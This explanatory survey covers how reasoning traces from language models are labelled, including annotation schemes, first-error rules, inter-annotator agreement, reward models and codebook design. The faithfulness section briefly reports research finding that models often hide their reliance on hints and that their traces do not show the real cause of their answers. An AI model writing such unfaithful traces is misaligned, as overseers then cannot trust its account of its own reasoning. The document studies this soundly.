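# Labelling the quality of reasoning in AI outputs: annotation schemes, agreement between annotators, and use in training

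## Labels for reasoning and what they are used for

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually write out some working before they give an answer. This working is called a reasoning trace. Labelling reasoning means reading traces and recording whether the answer is right, which step fails, what kind of mistake it is, or how strong the argument is. The work is done by an annotator, normally someone who knows the subject, or by a language model, which is then called a judge model.

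A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens and 5 loose pens, and it gives away 4 pens. A model asked how many are left writes four steps: (1) 3 × 12 = 36; (2) 36 + 5 = 41; (3) 41 + 4 = 45; (4) so 45 are left. The right answer is 37, and an annotator can record the failure in at least four ways.

| What the annotator judges | Label |
|---|---|
| The final answer | Wrong |
| The place where the working fails | First error at step 3 |
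| The kind of error | "Wrong operation" |
| The trace as a whole | 0.5 out of 1 |

An item is whatever receives one label. Here the item is the whole answer when the annotator writes "wrong" or "0.5", and a single step when the annotator names the error in step 3.

Each of these labels depends on a rule that somebody chose. The score of 0.5 depends on a rubric (written criteria for a score) that gives half the credit for counting the stock and half for handling the gift. The category is "wrong operation" rather than "calculation error" because 41 + 4 is 45. Step 4 follows correctly from step 3 but is still false, so anyone who labels every step needs a rule for mistakes carried forward from earlier steps. The annotation scheme is the full set of such rules. It specifies what annotators label, which labels exist and how to choose among them.

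### Why a right answer is not enough

A program could mark the pens problem by comparing the answer given, 45, with the correct answer, 37, which takes almost no computation. But if a trace runs 36 + 5 = 42 and then 42 − 4 = 37, the program marks the answer correct even though both lines are false, because the errors cancel.

A model can also reach the right answer to a very hard question despite a false step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 traces that three leading models wrote for 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard exam questions. They labelled the final answer and the first false step separately. The answer was right in 154 traces, and 24 of those contained a false step. In one of the 24, the error cancelled out. The model put the same wrong factor into two parts of a calculation, and because the factor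 could only be plus or minus one, multiplying it by itself gave one.

Only two of the 24 traces had no valid argument for their correct answer. In one of these, the question asked, among other things, which way a violin's resonance frequency moves when a mute sits on the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but amplitude is a different quantity, and the frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. In eight of the other traces, the error was in an exploratory passage or the model repaired it later. Seven more had errors in side remarks, and the remaining seven had slips that did not affect the requested result. The size of the problem therefore depends a good deal on what the scheme counts as an error. It also depends on the adjudicator, since the lead author had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 cases.

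Results in Olympiad mathematics were worse a year earlier. According to *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), the frontier models of that time often reached the right final answer through faulty solutions, so marking answers alone grossly overestimated their ability. Those models are now old, but marking only the final answer has the same weakness with any model.

Other questions have no answer key. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has realistic access to the true answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. One example is whether utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare) is the best moral theory. People can judge an objection to utilitarianism without settling that question. For instance, the objection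 that it struggles with infinite amounts of welfare is sensible against an unrestricted statement of the theory but nearly irrelevant to a version that covers only finite cases. Two readers could agree on this while disagreeing about utilitarianism itself. Cooper and colleagues built their collection of expert-rated arguments on the premise that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. They concede that they can hardly justify this premise in theory, and appeal instead to the experience that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important.

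### Measuring, diagnosing, training

The simplest use of labels is to measure how often a model's reasoning fails. Developers can also use them to evaluate checkers, the models that monitor other models' reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how a checker would score if it only compared the final answer with the answer key, without reading the reasoning. It would flag all 83 traces with wrong answers, pass all 130 clean ones and miss all 24 with correct answers but faulty reasoning. It would therefore catch 78% of the faulty traces and pass 100% of the clean ones, an average of 0.888. The best of the eight models that read the traces without the key averaged 0.844. Without labels on the steps, the answer-only checker would seem better at judging reasoning than the models that read it.

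Diagnosing why a model fails requires labels that sort its errors into categories. If most of a model's failures on word problems are labelled "wrong operation", a developer will look at how the model handles phrases such as "gives away"; if most are calculation errors, the developer will look at its arithmetic. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (2025) sorted failures into 11 categories and found that the most common types differed between models. GPT-4o-mini mainly made logical errors and chose unsuitable approaches, while incomplete reasoning accounted for 40% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's errors in calculus. Both models are long out of date, but this kind of finding is typical. The analysis covered only traces with wrong final answers, so it missed those in which errors cancelled out and produced a correct answer.

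Labels can also train a reward model, which learns to score outputs. Developers show it texts that people have labelled and adjust it until it predicts the labels well. Developers then use its scores in place of annotators' labels, including on texts that no person has read. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses for the scores. A developer can have a model write many answers to one question and keep the highest-scoring one, or can use reinforcement learning to change the answering model so that it produces high-scoring text more often.

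A reward model trained on human labels can score far more solutions than annotators could practically read. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on hand labels for 1,560 traces. At test time, their system generated 96 solutions to each of 1,319 problems, more than 126,000 in all.

### Outcome and process supervision

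A reward model can be trained on labels for the final result alone (outcome supervision) or for each reasoning step (process supervision). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) associates outcome reward models with the question "Does this answer end up correct?" and process reward models with "Are the reasoning steps sound?"

The pens trace has an outcome label of 0, for wrong. In the usual method, as Lambert describes it, the training program copies that label onto every word of the solution, so even "3 × 12 = 36" counts as a 0. That label is wrong for this line taken alone, but the same line also appears in solutions that end in the correct answer, 37. Over many examples, the reward model learns roughly how often a solution that starts this way ends correctly. Process supervision labels the four steps 1, 1, 0 and 0 under Uesato and colleagues' rule that everything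 from the first major mistake onward counts as incorrect. The two methods differ most on the trace with the cancelling errors, where outcome supervision labels "36 + 5 = 42" as a 1.

Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process supervision on school word problems. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. Their final answers were wrong about equally often, in 23.5% and 22.3% of cases. Annotators then read traces whose final answer was right, and found at least one bad step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. This favours process supervision, but these figures are averages over annotators, and changing how the annotators' judgements are combined shifts each one by more than the difference between the models. If an error counts only when both annotators found it, the first model's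 rate falls to 7.9%; if one annotator is enough, it rises to 31.7%. Under the same two rules, the imitating model's rate ranges from 4.8% to 18.0%.

The difference between outcome labels and step labels also shrinks when a reward model is used. Uesato and colleagues found that reward models trained only on outcome labels made predictions that agreed better with the step labels than with the outcome labels. This surprised them, and they warned that it might be specific to their dataset. Where it holds, a developer can get some of the benefit of step labels without collecting them. This matters because human step labels, such as those in PRM800K, a well-known mathematics dataset, are slow to make. Zheng and colleagues list many projects that generate step labels automatically or with little human help.

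### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which independent annotators give the same items the same labels. Researchers usually report it as a coefficient that corrects for agreement expected by chance. Validity is the degree to which a label measures what it is supposed to measure, and high reliability does not guarantee it.

Suppose three annotators are told to "mark the first step whose arithmetic is false" in the pens trace. They check 36, 41 and 45, find each sum correct, and all write "no error". They agree perfectly, but their labels are wrong as judgements of the reasoning, and thirty more annotators with the same instruction would only make the mistake look better established. A faulty answer key can likewise lead annotators who trust it to agree on wrong labels. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the official answer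 to be incorrect or physically defective in 16 of them.

If two annotators name different steps as the first error in one trace, at least one of them is wrong, so labels with low reliability cannot have high validity. Designers of annotation schemes therefore normally start with agreement, which is much easier to check than validity.

### What the text leaves out

The hardest threat to validity is that the trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Suppose the pens problem had ended with "my teacher thinks it is 45". A model might take 45 from the hint and then write steps that lead to it. The trace would still contain the line 41 + 4 = 45, and the annotator would still label it "wrong operation", but the model would not have reached 45 by misreading "gives away". A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026)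 defines reasoning as faithful if the question affects the answer through the trace, and as unfaithful if a shortcut from question to answer bypasses the trace. Such shortcuts are common. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether 80 graduates could tell from a reasoning trace which earlier sentence had influenced a later one. The researchers took traces for school mathematics problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite the later sentence. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as influential. Participants saw four earlier sentences and had to pick the only influential one. They were right 29% of the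 time, compared with 25% for guessing. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, and that shared choice was right only 40% of the time.

In one of those questions, a man buys 16 glasses at a discount. The model reached a total of $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" This doubt depended on the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model went straight on to state the total. Most readers instead traced the doubt to the line that calculated the discounted price.

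The example also shows a limit of the test. Deleting a pleasantry may change the wording that follows without affecting the solution, and the models could solve all of these problems easily. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a measure closer to what an annotator cares about. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in its trace and counted how often it reached its original final answer. A step is important if that rate jumps when the step is included. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote, in very similar words, that there might be an error. The first check changed nothing, but the second, which found a wrong sign in the position of a point, raised the rate from about 52% to about 94%.

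Du and colleagues then trained other models to find the important steps from the text alone. Of the steps these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were actually important when the trace ended in a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% when it ended in a right one. The text therefore carries some information about what drove the answer, but less when the reasoning succeeded. A step can also be logically necessary to the argument and still score zero for importance, because the model was going to reach the answer anyway.

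An annotator can still judge whether a step is true. Anyone can check a label like "first error at step 3" by reading the written argument. But the trace cannot establish the cause of an error, such as "the model confuses giving away with receiving". To test that explanation, one would have to change the problem, say by removing the teacher's hint or replacing "gives away" with "loses", and see whether the model still answers 45.

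## Choosing what to label and in what form

The pens trace was already divided into four numbered steps. Most traces are running text, so the designer of a scheme first has to decide what counts as one item. An item can be the whole answer, a step, a sentence, a passage of any length, or the link between two steps.

### Cutting a trace into items

Dividing the same text into steps differently can change the result. Two of the four steps in the pens trace are right. Joining the first two steps leaves only one of three right and moves the first error from step 3 to step 2. Joining the last two instead leaves two of three right.

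Developers commonly split a model's output into steps at the blank lines. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the resulting steps too uneven when building *ProcessBench*, a set of 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which experts marked the first error. Some solutions consisted of many short fragments that made no complete point, while others packed several points into one long paragraph. The team removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones. The model changed the wording in fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer changed.

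For *Hard2Verify*, a later set of solutions to Olympiad problems, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) prompted the models that wrote the solutions to mark where each step began and ended. They then discarded solutions made up of a few long, dense steps. Having the models mark the steps saves a round of editing but works only for text written on request, and discarding the dense solutions removes some of those that annotators would find hardest to label.

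Sentences are a finer unit, but the clauses of a sentence can have different roles. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for labelling the structure of traces, normally treats a sentence as one item but splits it in such cases. "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes two items, because the first half is a calculation and the second is a plan to check it.

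A published agreement figure may cover only how annotators label the pieces of a trace, and not how they divide the trace into pieces. For ReasoningFlow, one author divided 31 traces by hand, and pairs of annotators then independently labelled the same pieces. They reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89 on the role of each piece, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This shows that people can apply the labels consistently once the boundaries are fixed, but it does not measure whether two people would draw the same boundaries. Anyone who wants to reuse the scheme on new traces will need to know that too.

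Annotators can also draw the boundaries themselves. In span annotation, an annotator marks where a problem starts and ends and gives the passage a category. Passages may overlap, so one phrase can carry two labels. *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to translations, weather reports and propaganda. Span annotation suits prose that has no natural steps, but it makes annotators harder to compare. Suppose two annotators find the same mistake, but one marks "41 + 4 = 45" and the other marks only "+ 4". One measure the paper uses gives partial credit for the characters two marks share. The short mark lies inside the long one but covers only 3 of its 11 characters, so the pair scores 0.43 out of 1.

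### Links between steps

Suppose the model notices its mistake in the pens problem and corrects it. ReasoningFlow would turn the trace into a graph in which each piece of text has a role and each link to an earlier piece has a type.

| Line | Text | Role | Link to what came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 12 + 5 = 41. | Reasoning | Inferred from the problem |
| 2 | 41 + 4 = 45. | Reasoning | Inferred from line 1 |
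| 3 | But let me double-check. | Planning | Starts a check of line 2 |
| 4 | The shop gives 4 pens away. | Restatement | Repeats the problem |
| 5 | So 41 − 4 = 37. | Reasoning | Inferred from lines 1 and 4; corrects line 2 |
| 6 | The answer is 37. | Conclusion | Inferred from line 5 |

A list that only marks each step right or wrong records an error at line 2, but not that line 5 corrects it or that the answer depends only on lines 1, 4 and 5. The full scheme has eight roles and 14 types of link, including separate types for backtracking and for expressing doubt.

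Long traces contain many abandoned lines like line 2. Lee and colleagues had language models label 1,260 traces, and a judge model checked the reasoning steps in the mathematics and science traces. In the three reasoning models they studied, 79.6% of the faulty steps had no connection to the final answer. Another 6.0% fed into a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. The 79.6% figure may be too high, since a missed link makes an error look unused, and the model that drew the links matched the human-drawn graphs only moderately well (an F1 score of 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match). Even so, a scheme that fails a trace for any false step would fail many whose final argument is sound.

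Flat lists also work badly when a step is deliberately false. In a proof by contradiction, the writer assumes something false to refute it. An annotator who asks only whether each step is true will mark the assumption and much of what follows as errors. ReasoningFlow labels the false statement as an assumption, and its links show which later steps depend on it.

Labelling a full graph requires many decisions. The agreement check covered 1,657 pieces of text but 122,630 pairs of pieces, any of which might have had a link. One model, QwQ-32B, wrote an average of 456 pieces per competition problem. Mistakes in labelling roles can also cause mistakes in labelling links. Annotators disagreed, for example, over whether a sentence proposing to use the midpoint formula was reasoning or planning, and their choice determined the type of link that came next. Lee and colleagues point out that many uses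 need only part of the graph. For example, the roles alone are enough to separate reasoning from remarks such as "This is confusing".

### What a label means after the first error

Step 4 of the original pens trace inherits its error from step 3, so its label depends on the rule.

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | Right | Right | Wrong | No label |
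| Judge each step on its own | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Judge each step given the earlier ones | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Count inherited errors as wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

An annotator who judges each step on its own would accept step 3 here, because the sum is correct, and place the error in step 4. Judging steps separately works better for statements of fact, which an annotator can check without reading the rest.

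If annotators judge each step taking the earlier ones as given, they find the mistake and count it once. This is also more work, because they have to accept the wrong value, 45, and check what follows from it. In a long derivation, that can mean redoing pages of algebra with that value.

ProcessBench stopped at the first error because people can reasonably disagree about whether the steps after it are correct. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a step that finds x = 2 when x should be 3, after which the later steps may apply valid algebra to the wrong number. The annotators therefore gave each solution a single label, either the position of the earliest error or a code for "no error".

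The annotators found even this difficult, although they had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an entrance test. They hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions but told them to check every step regardless. Three experts labelled each solution. If they did not all agree, the team added a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth, until three had given the same label. If no three of the five agreed, the team discarded the solution. It discarded about 30% of solutions overall.

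Among the solutions ProcessBench kept, the first three experts agreed at once on 95.9% of the error-free solutions to school problems, but on only 47.8% of the faulty solutions in one Olympiad-level set. Part of the gap arises because experts who find an error must also agree on where it is. ProcessBench discarded the solutions on which the experts could not agree, so a checker will probably do worse on ordinary solutions than its score suggests.

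The solutions came from now-obsolete open models from 2024, but the rule is still in use. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, adopt it because correctness becomes ambiguous after the first error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still tests models by whether they find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. The rule works less well for traces in which the model corrects its own errors. ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps, and few annotators would object to stopping partway through one. But stopping at line 2 of the corrected pens trace would record a failure and leave out the correction.

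Hard2Verify labels every step and counts a step as wrong if it relies on an earlier error. In an example from its instructions, similar to the pens problem, step 1 is "1 + 1 = 3" and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, so both steps are incorrect. Pandit and colleagues took this rule from mathematics competitions, where a solution must be right throughout to earn full marks. They collected 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems from three leading models of 2025, and annotators labelled 1,860 steps. One annotator graded each solution, which then went through three rounds of review. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review.

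The instructions also cover omissions, which leave no text to mark. If a proof omits a case, the annotator marks its last step as wrong, since that is where the proof is presented as complete. If the gap is in an intermediate result, the annotator marks the step that states the result. For example, a proof about all real numbers might treat positive and negative numbers separately, but prove the positive part only for integers. The step that concludes that part is then wrong, and so is every later step that relies on it. Without such a rule, two annotators could notice the same omission and record it in different places.

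Under the strict rule, the number of incorrect steps is a poor measure of the number of mistakes. Annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as incorrect, but one early mistake can account for a long run of them. The rule also adds little information to a first-error label for the extra work involved. If each step depends on the one before, every step after the first error is automatically wrong, so the additional labels are informative only when some later steps do not depend on the error, as in a proof with separate cases.

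A designer who wants to count mistakes can give inherited errors their own label. Lee and colleagues distinguish direct errors from propagated ones. In the pens trace, step 3 would be a direct error and step 4 a propagated one. Anyone can work out the strict result or the first error from these two labels.

Labels on every step can generally be used in more ways. Pandit and colleagues used one set of labels to test checkers on three judgements: whether each step is right, whether the whole solution is right, and where the first error lies. Step and whole-solution results can differ greatly. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

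The form of the question also affects judge models. Pandit and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro find the first error in a solution either directly or by labelling every step, in which case they took the first "wrong" label as its answer. Labelling every step raised its score from 52 to 63 out of 100, on a measure that combines accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions. The same change lowered the score of a weaker model, Seed-OSS-36B, from 45 to 34.

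### Right, wrong and more than one question

Some steps in a reasoning trace, such as "But let me double-check", are neither right nor wrong. If those are the only two labels, annotators will usually label such steps right, and a trace full of them will have a high share of correct steps. A third, neutral label avoids this, and the mathematics dataset PRM800K has one. Annotators may also use it for steps they cannot decide about, so the instructions need to specify whether neutral means "makes no claim" or "not sure".

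Categories raise a similar problem when two apply. If the model had written "41 + 4 = 46", it would have chosen the wrong operation and also added wrongly. A scheme that allows only one category per item makes annotators choose, and those who choose differently will seem to disagree even if they noticed both mistakes. Letting them tick several categories avoids that but makes agreement harder to calculate. ProcessBench avoided the problem by not asking for categories. Its instructions describe mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors to help annotators recognise a faulty step, but Zheng and colleagues thought sorting errors into these types would be intractable.

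A score can be used to rank answers and express partial success, but it doesn't show why it was given. The pens trace would also have scored 0.5 if the model had miscounted the stock and handled the gift correctly. Some schemes for rating arguments therefore use several scores, as many as seven in one case.

A single label is often hard to assign because it combines several questions. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) separated these questions in REVEAL, a set of 1,002 answers that language models gave to general-knowledge questions. Annotators first said whether each step of an answer was relevant to the question, then whether it stated a fact, drew an inference, or did both. For a fact, they compared the step with paragraphs from Wikipedia and chose between full support, partial support, contradiction and no support. For an inference,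 they said whether it followed from the earlier steps.

One example in REVEAL asks whether California or Texas has more people. The answer gives Texas 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures. Under REVEAL's rules, the first step is labelled factually incorrect and the comparison is labelled a valid inference. An annotator with only the labels "right" and "wrong" would have to decide whether to judge the facts or the inference.

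REVEAL combines two of the rules for labelling steps that follow an error. A false fact does not affect the logic labels, because annotators assume all stated facts are true when they judge an inference. But after an illogical step, the correctness of later inferences is "undefined", much as in ProcessBench. An irrelevant step does not count against the answer.

Separate questions can also go to separate annotators. Jacovi and colleagues thought that comparing a claim closely with a source and following an argument were different skills that interfered with each other, so they made them two independent tasks. The separate labels showed that most failures concerned facts, since annotators accepted 1,063 of 1,250 inferences (85%) but only 200 of the 1,002 answers were correct throughout. Some of the claims labelled "no support" may well be true, because the label means only that at most three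 retrieved paragraphs failed to confirm the claim.

The separation did not produce high agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for factual support and 0.46 for logic, far below ReasoningFlow's 0.89. The comparison is not quite fair, because ReasoningFlow's annotators had helped write the scheme and were naming what a sentence does, which is easier than judging whether it is correct. REVEAL moved 18% of answers to a separate set of borderline cases because at least one step had no label that three of the five annotators agreed on. Keeping those cases, with the annotators' written reasons, seems better than discarding them, because they show a designer where the questions are unclear.

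### Shared categories or a checklist for each item

All the labels so far apply to every item. "Wrong operation" means the same thing in the pens problem as in any other word problem, so a developer can compare models or count errors across a dataset. But general categories are less helpful when good reasoning depends on the details of a case. An annotator can label moral advice "incomplete" without saying what it left out, and another annotator who chooses the same label may have a different omission in mind.

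*MoReBench* (2025) instead uses a separate checklist for each of its 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria in total, with at least 20 for each dilemma. Each criterion covers one point and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A second expert reviewed each list and could add or edit criteria.

In one of the dilemmas, the leader of a Himalayan expedition must decide whether to push on for unique medical data while a climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. A short checklist might have three criteria: noting that a rescue would be nearly impossible (+3), weighing the lost research against the danger (+2), and recommending hiding the symptoms from the team (−3). If the score is the share of the total weight earned, a trace that meets only the first criterion gets 3 points for that and 3 for avoiding the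 third, which is 6 out of 8, or 75%. None of the criteria depends on whether the trace recommends turning back, so traces with opposite conclusions can both score well.

*MoReBench* tested this on 30 dilemmas by having experts write strong reasoning for each of the two possible conclusions. The average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. Thirty cases are too few to detect a small bias, but a checklist that strongly favoured one side would probably have produced a clear difference.

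Checklists also turn a difficult judgement into many easier ones. Two experts who independently marked which criteria a response met reached 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. This figure does not measure whether two philosophers would write the same criteria for one dilemma, although most of the judgement now goes into writing them. A response loses no marks for an unforeseen flaw if no criterion mentions it.

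The experts also assigned every criterion to one of five shared dimensions, which allows some comparison across items. On average, traces met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful outcomes but only 47.9% of those for logical process, which covers how the reasoning weighs considerations against each other. Scale AI, a data company whose researchers worked on the benchmark, illustrates logical process with a chess academy whose students rely too much on an AI tutor. GPT-5-mini's reasoning recognized that fewer suggestions could encourage independent thinking but also make the tutor less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included the point that the tutor might hinder learning but did not use it in forming the answer. Part of the gap may come from the form of the criteria, since a trace can avoid a harmful recommendation by saying very little.

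On positive criteria, by contrast, longer traces have an advantage because they have more chances to mention each point. In several model families, a smaller model that wrote more scored higher than the largest one. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a length-adjusted score, in which a trace twice as long as another with the same result gets half the score. With that adjustment, the largest model came first in four of the five families. A ranking based on checklists thus depends heavily on how the scheme treats length, which a designer should decide before seeing the results.

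### Costs and uses

The unit to label and the form of the label can be chosen independently. REVEAL has annotators answer several questions about every step, while MoReBench applies a checklist to a whole trace.

| Choice | Main cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer, right or wrong | Does not locate the error | Comparing models on questions with an answer key |
| First error only | Ignores later mistakes and repairs | Testing checkers on short solutions |
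| Every step, inherited errors wrong | One slip can produce many wrong labels | Strict marking of proofs |
| Every step, given the earlier ones | Annotators must reason from false premises | Counting separate mistakes |
| Passages marked by the annotator | Boundaries differ between annotators | Detailed feedback on prose |
| Links between steps | Very many decisions per trace | Long traces that backtrack and correct themselves |
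| A neutral value | Annotators may use it for "not sure" | Traces with plans and side remarks |
| One category per item | Loses information when two apply | Simple counts of error types |
| Several categories per item | Agreement is harder to calculate | Diagnosing mixed errors |
| Separate questions about each step | More annotation time | Telling false facts from bad logic |
| One overall score | Hides the reason for the score | Ranking answers |
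| A checklist for each item | Experts must write and review every list | Questions with several defensible answers |

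## Building the categories and the codebook

Before annotators can apply a label like "wrong operation", the scheme's designers have to choose the categories and define each one in a codebook. In a top-down scheme, they take categories from logic, argumentation theory or earlier research, then look for examples in the traces. In a bottom-up scheme, they read the traces first and create categories for what they find.

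### Starting from theory

Logicians have already listed many invalid inferences, such as concluding that it rained from the facts that rain makes streets wet and the street is wet. Argumentation theory, which studies how people support claims in practice, adds questions such as whether the reasons are relevant and sufficient. Language model researchers have produced many criteria of their own, which *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts into four groups. The pens problem can illustrate them.

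| Criterion | Question | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does the step fit the information in the question or its sources? | "The shop has 4 boxes" |
| Validity | Is the inference or calculation free of errors? | "36 + 5 = 42" |
| Coherence | Do earlier steps supply what this one needs? | "41 − 4 = 37" as the opening line, with no explanation of the 41 |
| Utility | Does the step help to reach the correct answer? | "12 is an even number" |

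One step can fail several criteria. The sum in "41 + 4 = 45" is correct, but the step isn't grounded, because in the question the pens leave the shop. It also fails on utility, because it leads away from the correct answer, 37.

Lee and Hockenmaier consider coherence the most subjective of the four. Two research teams that annotated the same collection of science explanations disagreed on whether the step "A part of something is present in that something" was necessary.

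Borrowed category names can also mislead, because researchers use them in different senses. "Faithfulness" can mean that a trace reflects the computation behind the answer, but it more commonly means that the trace is consistent with the question and the earlier steps. Some papers use "hallucination" for both nonsense and unsupported claims, and others use it only for unsupported claims. A designer who borrows a category therefore has to adopt a specific definition too.

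Even a definition may leave some real cases unclear. The rubric in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) rates traces from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including factuality. A trace with "minor factual errors" gets a 4 for factuality, and one with "some factual errors or unsupported claims" gets a 3. A trace with one small unsupported claim could get either score.

The main advantage of a top-down list is that researchers can use it to compare tasks. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) took eight reasoning actions from earlier studies, among them "solution design", "code construction" and "verification and validation". Two experienced researchers checked the definitions for gaps and overlaps, and language models then applied them to 3,376 traces from four kinds of programming task. Two people relabelled a sample and agreed closely with the models (a kappa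 of 0.816). This agreement is good evidence that the categories are usable, but it can't reveal a missing category, because the people and the models chose from the same list.

### Starting from the traces

Most bottom-up schemes follow some version of grounded theory, a method for deriving concepts from data instead of testing concepts chosen beforehand. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced it in 1967, and researchers in education, health and software engineering have since adopted it.

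The first stage is open coding, in which annotators describe each piece of text in a few words of their own instead of choosing from a fixed list. For three failed solutions to word problems, they might write "adds the pens that the shop gives away", "multiplies when children share sweets" and "gets 36 for 41 − 4". Several people normally do this independently. *Team-Based Analysis of Large-Scale Qualitative Data*, a tutorial on analysing text-message surveys, describes teams in which at least two members each read about 100 answers per question and keep notes on recurring ideas.

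In constant comparison, the annotators check every new piece against the codes they already have. It may fit an existing code, need a new one, or show that a description should change. Here they would probably merge the first two codes into "wrong operation", since in both cases the arithmetic is correct but the operation doesn't suit the situation. The third code would stay separate, because the operation is right and the result is wrong.

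The annotators then group related codes in a stage called axial coding. "Wrong operation" and "wrong quantity" might go under "setting up the problem", and "calculation error" under "carrying it out". Some studies add selective coding, which reduces the groups to a few core categories. The annotators stop at saturation, when new traces add nothing new to the codebook.

Open card sorting is a simpler, related method. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) used it in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* to study the errors models make when predicting a program's output. They treated each failed trace as a card, grouped similar cards, and discussed the groups until all six authors agreed on nine categories.

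### A codebook built in four rounds

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, used grounded theory to find out what models do in their traces when they write code and fix bugs. Their categories name activities, but the procedure would be the same for errors. The researchers split the traces into segments at blank lines, split long segments again at words such as "Wait" and "Then", and gave each segment one label.

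| Round | Task | Model | Traces | Segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing code | Qwen3-32B | 12 | 474 |
| 2 | Writing code | QwQ-32B | 12 | 379 |
| 3 | Fixing bugs | Qwen3-32B | 12 | 665 |
| 4 | Fixing bugs | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12 | 772 |

Each round had four short, four medium and four long traces. Six of the twelve had led to correct code and six had not, and the annotators did not know which. This balance guards against a codebook that only describes short or successful reasoning. Three annotators did the open coding in the first round, and two of them applied and refined the codes in the other three. After the fourth round they found no recurring pattern that called for a new category or a changed boundary rule, so they froze the codebook at six categories:

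- **Sensemaking:** restating or clarifying the task.
- **Diagnosis and localization:** explaining a failure or finding the code that causes it.
- **Strategy formation:** choosing a plan before writing or changing code.
- **Verification:** checking a proposed answer.
- **Revision and repair:** changing an idea or draft after finding a problem.
- **Closure:** stating that the answer is ready.

The choice of tasks strongly affected the codebook. In the main sample, which the team labelled later, diagnosis and localization accounted for 46.1% of the bug-fixing segments and none of the code-writing segments. If the team had stopped after two rounds, the codebook might well have looked complete while lacking the most common activity in bug fixing.

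After the freeze, three annotators tested the codebook on 92 segments from eight new traces. All three chose the same label for 70 of them, with a kappa of 0.79. They discussed the other 22 and then sharpened the boundary rules, so the freeze applied only to the list of categories. Two annotators then labelled the main sample of 3,943 segments from 104 other traces and agreed on only 68.6%, with a kappa of 0.57. A third annotator independently labelled the 1,240 disputed segments, and the three settled them by discussion. They found no need for a seventh category.

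Huang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to boundary cases that remain common outside the development data. The test sample may also have been too easy, since its traces averaged about 12 segments, compared with 38 in the main sample and 48 in the development rounds. Researchers should test a codebook on traces as long and messy as those they will later annotate.

The absence of a seventh category is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the codebook has no "other" and annotators had to fit every segment into one of the six. The main sample left out traces of more than 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words), although Qwen3-32B's typical trace was longer than that on two of the three sets of tasks. None of the six definitions covers drafting code, but a model in the paper's opening example spends 1,541 of its 7,430 tokens doing so. Annotators presumably counted such passages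 as strategy formation, which would make planning look more common than it is.

Yin and colleagues' list has the opposite gap. It has a category for constructing code but puts debugging with testing under "verification and validation", so annotators using it can't measure how much of a trace goes into finding the fault. Comparing a finished bottom-up list with a published top-down one takes an afternoon and would expose gaps of both kinds. It is better to do this after open coding, because annotators who have seen a list tend to find what is on it.

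### Knowing when to stop

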